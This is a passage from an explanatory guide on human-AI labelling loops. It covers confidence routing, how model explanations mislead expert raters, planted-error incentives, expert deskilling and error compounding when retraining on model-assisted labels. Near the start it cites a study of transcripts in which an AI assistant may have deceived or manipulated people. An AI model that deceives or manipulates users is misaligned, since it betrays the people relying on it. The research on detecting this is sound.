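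The model's confidence predicted reasonably well whether it was right on a mixed set of 191 items, where the best confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.81. On 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving or manipulating someone, the model was right 77% of the time, but all 39 measures the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its errors. Recalibration could not have helped, because it does not change how items are ranked by confidence.

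These were also the tasks where people could help most. In one of the three sets of transcripts, the raters slightly outscored the model, and they were better at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. A router based on confidence could not have determined which transcripts to send to the raters and which to leave to the model.

A specialised model that estimates confidence may do better. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict whether its own answers were right. On two sets of deception items, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement between repeated answers. However, routing by this estimate didn't consistently beat the better single source on their new datasets.

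### When routing pays

If experts are reliable enough for their labels to count as correct, sending them an item can't make its label worse. Choosing items by the model's confidence is then better than choosing at random if errors are concentrated among the items it is least confident about. In the worked example, the 2,500 most uncertain items contain about 700 of the estimated 1,200 errors. Labelling them would cut the error rate from 12% to 5%, whereas labelling a random 2,500 would cut it only to 9%. With an AUROC of 0.5, as on the deception transcripts, choosing by confidence would do no better than choosing at random.

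Where experts also make mistakes, routing has to correct more labels than it spoils:

accuracy with routing = model's accuracy + share corrected − share spoiled

At the rates in Shi and colleagues' table, sending 1,000 random items to the raters would correct 127 of Sonnet's wrong answers and replace 155 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Routing would help only if the router found items on which the raters were right more often than Sonnet. A team can measure how often the raters and Sonnet are each right if it has an independent standard, such as biopsy results or the consensus of a separate expert panel.

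Routing worked best when people and the model were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. On a set of fact-finding questions, Sonnet scored 81.2% and the raters 80.4%, and one router reached 86.2%. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, and adding the raters did not clearly improve its score. Before building a router, a team should therefore check whether using a better model would raise accuracy more.

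The team should make these measurements separately for each kind of item. Confidence can have a good AUROC overall and still be useless for one group. Experts should label a larger random share of such a group, or all of it if errors would be serious. Signals from outside the model can also help. Bassi and colleagues, for example, used radiology reports to find suspicious masks. Retraining changes which items the model gets wrong and how confident it is, so the team needs to check the threshold on a fresh random sample every round.

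## Helping experts without steering their judgement

In the mammogram study, readers caught fewer of the model's misses when they could see its output. Some kinds of help may mislead readers less than others, so a team has to decide which parts of the model's work to show.

There are six main options. For an expert checking whether a sentence is true, they are:

- a filled-in label, such as "accurate", which the expert accepts or changes
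- a list of candidate labels
- evidence only, such as quotations from web pages, with no conclusion
- reasons, which explain what the evidence implies
- a confidence figure, such as 65%
- two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate"

Experts can also rely on a model too little, rather than too much, and get items wrong that the model got right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access made little use of what it got right.

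### A fact-checking experiment with ten conditions

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested five of the six options at Google DeepMind, all except the list of candidates. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw such a list corrected fewer of the model's errors than unaided raters did.

The task was to judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users as accurate or inaccurate. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority answer counted as correct.

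The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and judged the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common judgement. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that judgement.

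The human raters were online workers, not professional fact-checkers. Without help, they were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The model was right 87.7% of the time, but the raters were more accurate than the model on sentences where its confidence was low. A routing threshold of 0.62 sent 280 sentences to people.

Jain and colleagues then collected new ratings of the low-confidence sentences from ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. Each rater took part in only one group.

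The table shows the main results on the 280 sentences, split by whether the model's judgement was right. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
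| Evidence and reasons, no label | Higher | No clear change |
| Label only | Higher | No clear change |
| Label and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasons and label | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasons, label and confidence | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of 45% is a recalculation from that group's overall accuracy, which was 69.8%.

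Showing raters the evidence, reasons and label together raised accuracy most when the model was right and lowered it most when the model was wrong. The model was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111. Compared with unaided raters, people who saw all three would get about 25 more of the 169 right, but about 18 fewer of the 111. The net gain is only 7 sentences, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

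Search results with selected evidence were the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, which is about 16 more sentences judged correctly. This is probably because the quotations were often sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Neither the confidence figure nor the warnings prevented over-reliance. The figure was never above about 62% on these sentences, and the display described such figures as low, yet raters who saw it with a label still did worse when the model was wrong. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors who had been taught about AI's limitations.

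This may not have been a fair test of showing raters two opposing arguments. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition. Many of them may have ignored the arguments.

### How strong the result is

The finding that reasons and a label can mislead raters is better supported than the finding that quotations help. Accuracy fell when raters saw evidence, reasons and a label (p < 0.001). Search results and evidence raised accuracy overall (p = 0.023), but with nine kinds of help to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time.

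A kind of help may still be unsafe even if it showed "no clear change". The largest drop among the conditions with only a label, or with reasons but no label, was almost as large as the drop for a label with a confidence figure, which did count as clear.

The best kind of help also depends on how often the model is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, showing everything except the confidence figure would beat showing evidence alone once the model was right on more than about 74% of the items:

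86*r* + 45(1 − *r*) > 79.3*r* + 64(1 − *r*) when *r* > 0.74

where *r* is the share of items the model gets right. On the 280 routed sentences that share was only 60.5%. A team that tests a form of help on ordinary items and then uses it only on uncertain ones could therefore choose the wrong form. Even above 74%, the errors that remain would more often be the model's own, which matters if the team is going to train on the labels.

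### What people added to the model

Jain and colleagues combined human and model judgements, using the model's for 1,638 sentences and human majority votes for the other 280. They collected more ratings for the evidence-only version so that each sentence had enough votes.

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Right out of 280 | Right out of the other 1,638 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 | 1,682 / 1,918 = 87.7% |
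| Unaided raters | 200 (71.3%) | 1,513 | 1,713 / 1,918 = 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence | 237 (84.5%) | 1,513 | 1,750 / 1,918 = 91.2% |

The reported total for the last row is 91.3%, and the small difference comes from rounding.

A 13-point improvement on the 280 sentences raises overall accuracy by only 2 points, because those sentences make up 15% of the total. The model also made about 125 of its 236 errors on sentences where it was confident, so even perfect human ratings on the 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

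The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

### The benefit disappeared with practice

The evidence may not be the main reason for the rise from 71.3% to 84.5%. The unaided votes came from the first experiment, while the evidence-assisted votes came from a later round open to earlier participants, who had more practice.

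A final round of experiments, with raters from the same pool, suggests that practice also improved scores. Unaided raters individually scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% and close to the 75.1% that individual raters had scored with evidence in the previous round. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and raters who saw the model's full output, including its confidence, scored lower, at 70.0%.

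Routing still helped. Total accuracy was 90.3% with unaided majority votes on the 280 sentences, 90.5% when voters saw evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

Radiologists have far more practice at their work than these raters had at fact-checking, so evidence might add little for them. It could still help if it included something they didn't know, such as the result of an earlier scan. A team should test the kind of help it offers on its own experts and repeat the test as they gain experience.

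Every kind of help also slowed raters down, and search results on their own slowed them most, perhaps because people read them closely when they had nothing else to go on. Evidence therefore suits uncertain items that are hard to judge. Where most of the work is drawing, as with tumour outlines, a proposed outline can save drawing time, which a list of relevant facts can't.

### Why paying for accuracy can fail

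Checking a model's answers takes effort, and that effort changes the answer less often as the model improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses how this affects reviewers who are paid according to their accuracy.

Suppose the model is wrong on a share *p* of items, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e* catches that share of its errors. An effort of 0 means accepting everything, and an effort of 1 means catching every error. The reviewer's accuracy is then:

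1 − *p* + *pe*

Suppose also that the effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars per item, so that catching every error costs 50 cents. If the team pays *R* dollars for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected gain per item is:

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

This is highest when *e* = *Rp*, so the team must pay 0.8/*p* dollars per correct answer to get a reviewer to catch 80% of errors.

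| Model's error rate | Accuracy with no checking | Accuracy if the reviewer catches 80% of errors | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 96% | $4 |
| 2% | 98% | 99.6% | $40 |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.96% | $400 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents in every row, but the pay has to rise because most of it goes to answers that would have been right without checking.

Yin and colleagues call this problem incentive collapse. They prove that it affects any payment rule based only on accuracy, including spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Under some of these rules, the required payment may rise more slowly than in the table, but it still grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

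Their remedy is to plant errors. On a random share of items, the team shows a wrong model output for which it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. Reviewers know the share and the bonus but not which items are planted. With the same cost of effort, the best effort for the reviewer is now:

*e* = share of planted errors × bonus

The model's own error rate no longer appears in the formula. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $16, the reviewer's best choice is to catch 80% of errors. The bonuses then cost an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $16, or 64 cents per item, whether the model is wrong on 20% of items or 0.2%. The team must also pay people to prepare and review the planted items.

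### What the payment model leaves out

The bonus alone is not enough when there are only two possible labels, because a reviewer could earn every bonus by reversing every label the model proposed. The equations rule this out by assuming that reviewers never change a correct label. A real scheme would also need to check for unnecessary changes.

The equations also assume that reviewers respond only to money and how much effort the work takes. A doctor may check carefully because a patient's treatment could depend on the result, or because colleagues will see the work. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated annotators who followed similar equations, so we can't tell from the estimated budget savings of 70% to 80% how much a team with real reviewers would save.

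Real raters sometimes over-rely on a model even when they have good reason to check it. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus seemed to slow them down, and unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasons and label still did much worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided.

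The model was wrong on almost 40% of the 280 sentences, so incentive collapse is an unlikely explanation. The raters may have made an effort and found the model's reasons convincing. In that case, hiding the reasons would probably help more than raising their pay.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also save effort by passing the work to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants recruited through the platform Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

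Both figures concern writing. People have less reason to open a chatbot for a label that takes one click, and specialists may behave differently from crowdworkers. But some people who use chatbots may not admit it, and newer models can handle more kinds of labelling.

The main danger for a loop is that labels assumed to be blind may not be. If two annotators consult the same chatbot, their kappa may rise without their labels becoming more accurate. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model being tested, that model's score may rise too.

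Ordinary attention checks are unlikely to reveal chatbot use. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, used four test questions drawn from items on which people had agreed very strongly. Such questions can identify annotators who misunderstand the task or click at random, but a chatbot would probably get them right.

Careless work is expensive even when a team detects it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The study had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. They were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts, but the student sample was too small to rule out chance.

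A small group of people the team knows may therefore be cheaper than a large anonymous one. The team can also more easily explain to them why they may use a chatbot for some items but not for blind labels.

### Whether experts lose their unaided skill

Reference sets and audit samples depend on experts who can label well without a model. If working with one weakens that ability, new blind labels will become less accurate, and the team may not notice.

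The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared examinations without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

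A drop of that size within three months would be alarming, but the study can't show that the software caused it. The patients in the two periods differed, and it isn't clear whether those examined without the software afterwards were chosen at random. The researchers adjusted for some differences but didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

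Two later studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After |
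|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant rise was among less experienced doctors while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' rate without the software was no different from their starting rate.

This result doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some of their patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might be temporary.

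*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer in design to the Polish study. One centre put the software in half of its examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. The detection rate without the software did not decline. Doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could have hidden a small loss.

Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one is still possible. None of them tested experts who label images for a model. The risk may be greater for new experts, who might never learn to do the work unaided if they start by correcting a model's labels.

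### Blind first answers and rotation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list ways to keep human reviewers attentive and skilled. Three suit a labelling loop particularly well: blind first answers, rotation and planted errors. The paper argues from earlier research and does not test these methods.

With blind first answers, the expert labels each item before seeing the model's output, and may then change the label. The team keeps the blind label and, if it has an independent standard for the correct labels, can directly measure over-reliance on the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 items and an expert's first answers are right on 30 of them. If the expert keeps 24 of the right answers but changes 6 to match the model's wrong ones, the over-reliance rate is 6 / 30, or 20%.

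The team should store both answers, because the final one may be better but is no longer blind.

The drawback is that the expert has to do the work before getting any help. This matters little for a yes-or-no decision, but outlining a tumour by hand first would take up the time that a proposed outline saves. As a compromise, the expert could record whether there is a tumour and roughly where it is before seeing the proposed outline. The expert could also give a complete answer before seeing the model's on a random share of the items.

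Rotating experts between aided and unaided work keeps them in practice and provides a steady supply of blind labels. A team can use these labels for its audit sample and to track each expert's unaided accuracy. However, rotation may not fully protect experts' skill. The Polish doctors also worked both with and without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

### Planted errors

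Planted errors test whether experts notice the model's mistakes under normal working conditions. A team can set up the test as follows:

1. Collect real mistakes by the model that experts have already corrected. If there are too few, create more by altering correct outputs.
2. Tell the experts that the queue will contain planted errors, but not which items they are.
3. Mix the planted errors into the normal queue at random. Don't give experts items they have seen before.
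4. Count how many planted errors each expert corrects, and how often the expert changes labels that are known to be right.
5. Replace any planted errors that experts missed with the known right labels before training on the data.

The fourth step includes correct labels because an expert who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Yin and colleagues prefer to plant the model's real past mistakes because they look the same as its other errors. Altered outputs are easier to produce in large numbers, but experts may learn to recognise them, and an expert who can always tell which errors are planted has no extra reason to check anything else. Outlines need particular care because a small change may leave an outline that a careful expert would rightly accept, while a large change is obvious at a glance.

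#### A worked case

Suppose experts catch 35 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 35 / 50, or 70%. Because 50 is a small sample, the team should also calculate a range. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *c* is the catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *c* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, this gives:

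(0.738 ± 0.133) / 1.077 = 0.56 to 0.81

The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If the model made 400 errors in the same batch and experts caught about 70% of them, about 120 would remain in the finished labels. Catch rates across the plausible range would leave between about 76 and 175.

A test of this size can reveal a serious problem but not a small change. Chance could easily explain a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60% between rounds. With 200 planted errors and a 70% catch rate, the range would narrow to 63–76%. Smaller teams can combine the results of several rounds, as long as the model, the form of help and the type of planted error stay much the same.

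The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, experts catch less than 70% of the real ones. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may keep experts more alert, so they might catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes if the team stopped planting errors.

#### Responding to a low catch rate

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that someone needs a break, different work or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. If experts expect this reuse, they may concentrate on finding planted errors and neglect other parts of the job.

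Experts may also miss many planted errors because of the model's help. A team can test this by randomly assigning planted errors to two versions of the labelling screen, one that shows the model's label and reasons and one that shows only the evidence. If experts catch clearly more errors with only the evidence, the team should change the screen before blaming the experts.

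## Retraining on labels the model helped to make

When an expert misses a model's mistake, the mistake enters the training data and the next model can learn it. Suppose a model that outlines kidney tumours also outlines some harmless cysts:

1. The model marks a cyst as a tumour on a new scan.
2. The reviewer misses the mistake and accepts the outline.
3. The scan joins the training set with the cyst labelled "tumour".
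4. The next model trains on that label and marks similar cysts with more confidence.

The higher confidence makes the mistake harder to remove. If the team sends experts only the items the model labels with low confidence, nobody may look at those cysts again.

### Random and systematic errors

A wrong label does more damage when the other labels don't contradict it. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 cysts and 100 of them are labelled "tumour". If those 100 are scattered at random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one for every kind of cyst, and the model will probably learn that cysts aren't tumours. If the 100 are instead all the cysts with calcium deposits, the error rate is still 10%, but the model has no correct example of that kind and will learn that calcified cysts are tumours.

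Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. A language model answers a question, an automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A faulty mark has a similar effect to a wrong label. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study it cites, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the marks reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were right. But the same model learned nothing when half the marks were reversed, and a different model collapsed at 30%.

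Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming tasks. Randomly reversing 20% of the test results lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. But the researchers drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with a wrong result on one pass usually had the right one on the next, whereas a wrong label in a dataset stays wrong on every pass.

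A model's own mistakes are a closer match to the errors in a labelling loop. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers to mathematics problems with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered scores by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 8.5 to 10 points, depending on the test. Earlier studies had reported smaller losses, partly because at least 16% of their supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang attribute the losses they found to a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for answers it already tended to give.

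When random answers replaced every correct answer, they did even more harm than the model's own mistakes and left the model worse than before training. Random errors average out only if enough correct labels remain.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why a model's own mistakes are dangerous as labels in reinforcement learning. If a label is wrong and the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer, training rewards the model for it, but if the model never gives that answer, it learns nothing from the label. Labels of the second kind still lower performance. With only 800 training problems, raising their share from 10% to 50% cut the average score from 44.5% to 36.1%. When the model proposes the labels, every mistake that a reviewer misses is an answer the model can give, so training can reward it.

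Some models also learn wrong labels more readily than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. On one set of mathematics problems, a Llama model fitted the wrong answers almost as quickly as the correct ones.

### An illustrative model

A simple equation shows how a reviewer's catch rate affects later rounds. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast for a real loop:

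next error = *f* + *k*(1 − *c*) × current error

Here *f* is the error rate the model would have after training on perfect labels, *c* is the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch, and *k* is the share of the remaining label error that the next model learns. The value of *k* is low for random errors and close to 1 for systematic ones.

Suppose *f* is 4%, *k* is 1 and the first model is wrong on 10% of items. If reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 3% of the labels are still wrong and the next model's error rate is 4% + 3% = 7%. If they catch only 20%, the next model's error rate is 4% + 8% = 12%.

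| After round | Error if reviewers catch 70% | Error if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Long run | 5.7% | 20.0% |

The long-run figure is the point at which the next error equals the current one:

*f* / (1 − *k*(1 − *c*))

With a catch rate of 20%, the model gets worse every round even though the experts correct some of its mistakes. Lowering *k* so that the next model learns only half the label error cuts the long-run error rate from 20% to 6.7%.

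Blind labels also help, because they don't carry the model's mistakes. If a random fifth of the training labels are blind and correct, only the other four fifths can pass on the model's errors. With a 20% catch rate, the long-run error rate is then 4% / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 11%.

A team can estimate *k* by training two models from the same starting point on the same few hundred items, one with blind labels and one with labels that experts made by reviewing the model's proposals. Suppose 3% of the reviewed labels are wrong, and the two models have error rates of 4% and 5.5% on the reference set. The 3% label error added 1.5 points, so *k* is about 0.5. The estimate will be rough because there are so few items.

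#### When some errors are harder to see

Using a single catch rate for all errors can underestimate a loop's long-run error rate. Suppose the model makes two kinds of error, each with an *f* of 2% and a *k* of 1, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If the two kinds start out equally common, the average catch rate is 57.5%, which gives a long-run error rate of about 7%. When the two kinds are calculated separately, the obvious errors settle at 2.1% and the subtle ones at 10%, for a total of 12.1%.

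By then, the reviewers would be catching only a third of all errors, even though they would be as careful as at the start, because most of the obvious errors would be gone and the subtle ones would have accumulated. A falling catch rate on the model's real errors therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become careless. Planted errors of a fixed type and difficulty are a better test of that.

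#### What the equation leaves out

- More training labels usually reduce *f*, but the equation keeps it constant.
- Labels from earlier rounds usually stay in the training set, so the newest errors affect only part of it.
- Experts sometimes change a right label to a wrong one.
- The catch rate may fall as experts come to trust the model, or rise as they learn its habits.
- Teams often choose difficult items for labelling, so the model's error rate on those items may be higher than on ordinary ones.
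- Label drift can change which labels count as errors.

The equation can also give error rates above 100%. If reviewers catch nothing and *k* is 1, the error rate rises by 4 points a round without limit.

### Model collapse and the first replies

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups studied what happens when models train repeatedly on other models' output. According to the literature review in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Shumailov and colleagues found that the output of generative models drifted away from real data and lost variety, which researchers called "model collapse". Other studies found that even a small share of generated data could do harm.

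Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that errors can build up when each round of model-generated data replaces the last, but that the error remains bounded if new data are added to the original data. Other work found that mixing in fresh real data also keeps training stable.

A bounded error rate can still be high. In the illustrative model, it is bounded at 20% when the catch rate is 20%. Keeping old data prevents a runaway decline, but the model also needs new information to improve.

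### How good the checking must be

A verifier can supply that information by rejecting bad labels. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate it needs to be when there are two possible labels. Let φ be the probability that it keeps a right label and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before checking is below

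1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This condition holds exactly when right labels outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier keeps. If a verifier keeps 98% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, up to about 77% of the labels it checks can be wrong. If it keeps 98% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, the limit is still about 55%.

These limits are very generous because, as Yi and colleagues point out, the theory treats wrong labels as random noise, which means *k* is close to 0 in the illustrative equation. The limits are not reassuring about the calcified cysts, where nearly all the labels may be wrong even if 95% of labels in the whole dataset are right.

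*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a similar minimum for reinforcement learning. The checker must be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, or more training won't help and may do harm. Above that minimum, accepting wrong answers tends to do more damage than rejecting right ones.

Feng and colleagues also tested verification in practice. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, then trained new models on its answers. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had trained on, produced a worse model. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

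However, a better model isn't always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Both models are now old, but a team should still measure how often a verifier accepts right and wrong labels from the team's own model, rather than assume that a stronger model will verify better.

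Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained agents on command-line tasks. Removing failed examples raised the score on harder tasks from 53.2 to 55.4 with less than half the data, but the gain was no larger than the reported variation in the scores. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites a study in which using model-written tests to filter programs brought no improvement.

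#### A biased verifier

Yi and colleagues studied many rounds of retraining with a verifier that has a consistent bias. In their mathematical model, the retrained model moves towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. It approaches the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but if the verifier is slightly biased, it improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. Stricter checking gets the model to its end point faster but doesn't change where that is.

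They also tested the idea on a model that generates handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of generated images that looked most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. However, the strongest verifier had also been trained on the 60,000 images, so it added information that the initial model lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

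Experts can be biased in the same way. If radiologists consistently draw tumour edges too far out, the model will learn to do the same. Their blind labels will have the same bias, so the reference set won't reveal it. The team would need an outside standard, such as measurements of the tumours after surgery.

#### Stricter checking can backfire

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that knows the true answers and accepts any label within a set distance of them. When they retrained only part of the model, shortening this distance first reduced the error and then increased it. A stricter verifier accepts fewer labels to train on, and under some conditions these are mostly labels the model already got right.

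When they retrained the whole model with a tight enough limit, the effect of the initial error shrank by a constant factor each round. The illustrative equation behaves the same way when *k*(1 − *c*) is below 1.

### What carries over to expert correction

A loop with experts is safer than most of these experiments in some ways and riskier in others.

| Common assumption in the research | A loop with expert correction |
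|---|---|
| A model generates the inputs as well as the answers | The scans or texts are real, and only the labels come from the model |
| New data replace old data | The team can keep every earlier label |
| The verifier can only accept or reject | The expert can correct the label |
| The verifier judges by a fixed rule | The expert may lean towards the model's proposal, and may change over time |

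The biggest advantage of expert review is probably that experts can correct the model's outlines. Redrawing a bad outline keeps the scan in the training set and trains the model on a case it got wrong. A verifier that only rejects bad outlines removes those scans, and difficult scans are the most likely to be removed.

The main danger is that experts rely too much on the model. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, the verifier's bias stays the same while the model moves towards it. In a loop, the expert can also move towards the model, and both may end up wrong. Keeping the original labels helps only if they are accurate and cover the kinds of item the model gets wrong. For example, fifty seed scans with no calcified cysts can't correct the model's mistakes about them.

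### Raw, AI-verified and human-corrected labels

Carion and colleagues compared three kinds of training label in an experiment with SAM 3. As in the timing experiment, the subject was food and drink, which was new to both SAM 3 and the AI verifiers. The researchers trained a base model on the rest of their main dataset, then prepared labels for food images in three ways:

- **Raw labels:** SAM 3 drew the masks, using broader terms that it already handled well in place of the specific names of foods.
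- **AI-verified labels:** AI verifiers checked the raw labels, but nobody corrected them.
- **Human-corrected labels:** people both checked and corrected the raw labels.

The researchers trained the same base model further on increasing amounts of each kind. In one version of the experiment they used only the new food data, and in the other they mixed it in equal parts with the older, high-quality data on other subjects.

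| | Mixed with older data | New food data only |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | Small improvement, far behind the other two | Worse than when mixed |
| AI-verified labels | Slightly behind human-corrected labels at first, then caught up | Worse than when mixed, and further behind human-corrected labels |
| Human-corrected labels | Best at smaller amounts of data | Worse than when mixed |

The model trained on both the older data and AI-verified labels eventually outperformed the system that had labelled its food images. Carion and colleagues credit the quality of the older data. A team can therefore get good results from imperfect new labels if it doesn't train on them alone.

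The main remaining weakness of the AI-verified labels was missing objects, which only people could add. In medicine, a missing object might be a second tumour, which is a strong reason to keep experts correcting labels even if AI verifiers check them.

The experiment covered only one round. Nobody used the resulting model to label more food images for training another model, so the results can't show whether the errors in AI-verified labels would compound.

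### Running a round so that it can be undone

#### Record where each label came from

Makrehchi recommends that labels from a model have "traceable provenance", meaning a record of how each one came about. The argument is based on general principles, not an experiment, but the practical benefit is easy to see. As well as the expert, date and guide version, the record should contain:

- the version of the model that proposed the label, and its original proposal
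- whether the expert labelled the item blind, accepted the proposal or corrected it, or whether no expert saw it
- the version of any AI verifier that accepted it
- the rounds in which the label was used for training

If the team discovers in round 4 that the round 2 model had been marking calcified cysts as tumours, it can use these records to find every tumour outline that the model drew and nobody changed. Without the records, it would have to recheck the whole dataset.

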